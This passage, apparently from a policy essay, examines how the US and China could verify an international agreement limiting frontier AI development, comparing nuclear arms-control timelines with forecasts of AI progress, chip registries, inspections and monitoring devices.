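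At that point the single word becomes a disadvantage, because a government accused of cheating would want to see the evidence and its accuser would have none to show. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, in which trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the legal SS-25. Experts have no comparable measurement for what an AI system will do.

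Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI inspectors could help once AI development needs fewer data centers. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold objects that such inspectors do not exist and may not exist until AI has passed the point where they were needed. He gives four reasons why outsiders will misjudge a rival's progress. Chips and data centers are poor guides to it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 by releasing a strong model that cost far less than rival American models. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, many separate laboratories may contribute to it, and the spying needed to follow it could provoke a crisis.

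Agreed inspections would partly answer Arnold's objection. An inspector invited into DeepSeek would probably have known about its model in advance. But inspections would not slow down a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and each additional laboratory would need its own inspectors. The objection is therefore strongest before an agreement, when governments have only their spies but need reliable information to make the first threats under MAIM.

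### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have drafted treaties, although no government has asked to sign one. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes restrictions on research that could advance frontier AI or endanger the verification methods. The paper acknowledges that the political will is lacking and recommends starting with transparency measures. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 as perhaps the closest comparison, because of its detailed technical requirements and elaborate verification. The comparison is discouraging because START took nine years to negotiate.

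On 24 November 2026, American, Chinese and other researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries on verification. The paper does not bind either government, but negotiators will need specialists on both sides who have already argued over the details.

The National Institute for Public Policy objects that negotiators cannot count and cap AI. This objection is strongest for talent and algorithms, which cameras cannot record. But inspectors could count compute and chip factories, which the institute also lists among the inputs the two countries are competing over.

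### How long diplomacy has taken

The US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced the agreements of 1972.

| From | To | Time | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test, July 1945 | SALT agreements, May 1972 | Nearly 27 years | Satellites |
| Opening of SALT, November 1969 | SALT agreements, May 1972 | 2.5 years | Satellites already in orbit |
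| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | About 10 months | Detection from outside the country |
| Iran's interim deal, November 2013 | JCPOA, July 2015 | About 20 months | An inspectorate already at work |

In all the quicker negotiations, the parties already had the means to check the result. The ten months between the Cuban crisis and the test ban treaty also make arms control look quicker than it is, because talks had begun years before and the treaty left out underground tests. For an agreement on AI, the US and China would start with satellites and spies, but without trusted monitoring devices or an inspectorate.

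### How long AI may leave

Forecasts for AI differ by decades. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both companies were describing their own work, and Anthropic's figure relied on ratings made by its own models. People still supervised the research, so neither company had begun an intelligence recursion.

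The AI Futures Project allows more time in its Plan A scenario. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two governments in that scenario reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. These dates assume that governments cooperate. For development at full speed, the AI Futures Project's worked example allows 18 months between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

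The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with a good forecasting record) in 2047, if it arrives this century. But the survey's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A recursion needs AI that is good at AI research, which could come many years before AI that is better than most lawyers and architects.

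### When verification would arrive in time

Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a chip registry in less than a year. They allow one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside each chip in a tamper-proof case, and another year to make enough of them and fit them to existing chips. Plan A also allows one to two years to develop the verification technology. These estimates assume serious effort. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against attack.

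The next table shows when verification would be ready if work and talks began in January 2027. The dates are based on 12 months to prepare human inspections, 36 months for the devices, and talks as long as each of the three quicker negotiations.

| | Talks last 10 months | Talks last 20 months | Talks last 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors, prepared during talks | January 2028 | September 2028 | July 2029 |
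| Human inspectors, prepared after talks | November 2028 | September 2029 | July 2030 |
| Devices, built during talks | January 2030 | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Devices, built after talks | November 2030 | September 2031 | July 2032 |

If OpenAI meets its target of March 2028, only human inspectors prepared during unusually quick talks would already be at work. If AI then surpassed human scientists within 18 months, by September 2029, inspectors prepared during the talks would start work before that date in all three columns, though only two months before it in the slowest case, and the devices would be too late in all three. On Plan A's schedule, every combination would be ready before the pause in 2035. On the survey's dates, even the slowest combination would be ready more than 14 years early.

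Talks as long as those for START would end in January 2036, too late for Plan A's pause. Governments that fear an early date therefore have good reason to plan for human inspectors and to start developing the devices before there is a treaty, since waiting for one would delay the devices by the full length of the talks.

Verification also has to keep working as compute grows. Gan models a pause in which the leading country stops while compute keeps doubling every six months. A state that cheats later in the pause has more compute, so it needs less time to catch up. In his example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. The other side then has less time to respond and has to monitor more closely, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends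 this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

Gan chose these figures for illustration, and the model leaves out the danger that inspections will reveal secrets. The direction of the result is more reliable than its dates. A five-year pause like Plan A's would need either much cheaper monitoring than the example assumes or a limit on new chips, which would slow the growth that shortens the warning. Relaxing chip controls to win Beijing's consent would shorten the warning further. In the model, a country six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

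### How fast a recursion could go

Abecassis fears that a recursion could happen too quickly to detect. His essay for MIRI doesn't say how long one would take, but Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks, and reply that most projections are months to years.

How long a recursion takes determines what kind of inspection is useful. If inspectors visit every 30 days and a recursion takes 10 days, there is a one-in-three chance that a visit falls during it. If it takes six months, they will visit about six times. If it takes only days, governments would need devices that stop the chips automatically, or a limit set well before the point where a recursion becomes possible.

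Hendrycks and Khoja have the better case on present evidence, because training runs and experiments take time even when no human is involved. But progress could still be much faster near the end than the average pace suggests. In Gan's version of the 18-month path, AI needs about 15 months to get halfway and covers the rest in about three. Inspectors would have more than a year to notice such a recursion, but a government that waited until the danger was obvious might have only weeks. So even the slower forecast supports Abecassis's advice to draw the line early.

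### Whether threats buy time or use it up

A threat or an act of sabotage gains time if it delays AI by more than it delays verification. Delaney's estimates concern attacks that slow AI by at least six months. After NATO's missiles arrived in 1983, the superpowers stopped nuclear talks for more than a year. If sabotage slowed AI by six months and interrupted negotiations for twelve, the two governments would lose six months overall. Algorithms might also keep improving. At the threefold yearly rate, a forbidden run would need about 42 percent fewer chips six months later, which would make its site easier to hide.

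Threats would probably hinder work on verification devices most, because a government that expected sabotage would be even less willing to install one its rival had helped design. Each side could still develop devices at home, but neither could be sure that the other had not built in a secret way to bypass its own.

Fear can also speed up diplomacy, as it probably did after the Cuban crisis. A supporter of MAIM could argue that calm talks would never lead to inspections, in which case losing a year matters little. But the test ban followed quickly because the two sides could already detect the tests it banned. If a scare came before the inspectors and devices were ready, the two governments would be eager for an agreement they couldn't check.

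### What could be ready beforehand

A government can do much of the work of building verification without its rival's consent. It can require companies to register their chips and report transfers, protect staff who disclose violations, and pay hackers to attack the proposed verification devices. It can require developers to keep records of their training runs, so that inspectors could later check what happened before the agreement. Most of these measures would be useful for domestic regulation even if no treaty followed.

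Export controls offer a chance to practice verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which an auditor directs someone around a distant data center to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they were. It suggests that such checks could test methods for later AI agreements. This practice would be useful, but Chinese officials may distrust methods first used to enforce American export controls.

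The two countries would have to do some of the preparation together. For example, neither would trust the shared cluster for rerunning jobs unless they had built it jointly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that rivals who develop verification methods jointly will have more confidence in them, and cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which observation flights could carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. It also warns that some methods may reveal unknown properties of a model and so help a rival improve its own. Joint teams could reduce that risk by working on small, openly published models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification research could also serve as a guide for evaders. The teams might therefore publish their general designs but keep any weaknesses they find secret until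 those are fixed.
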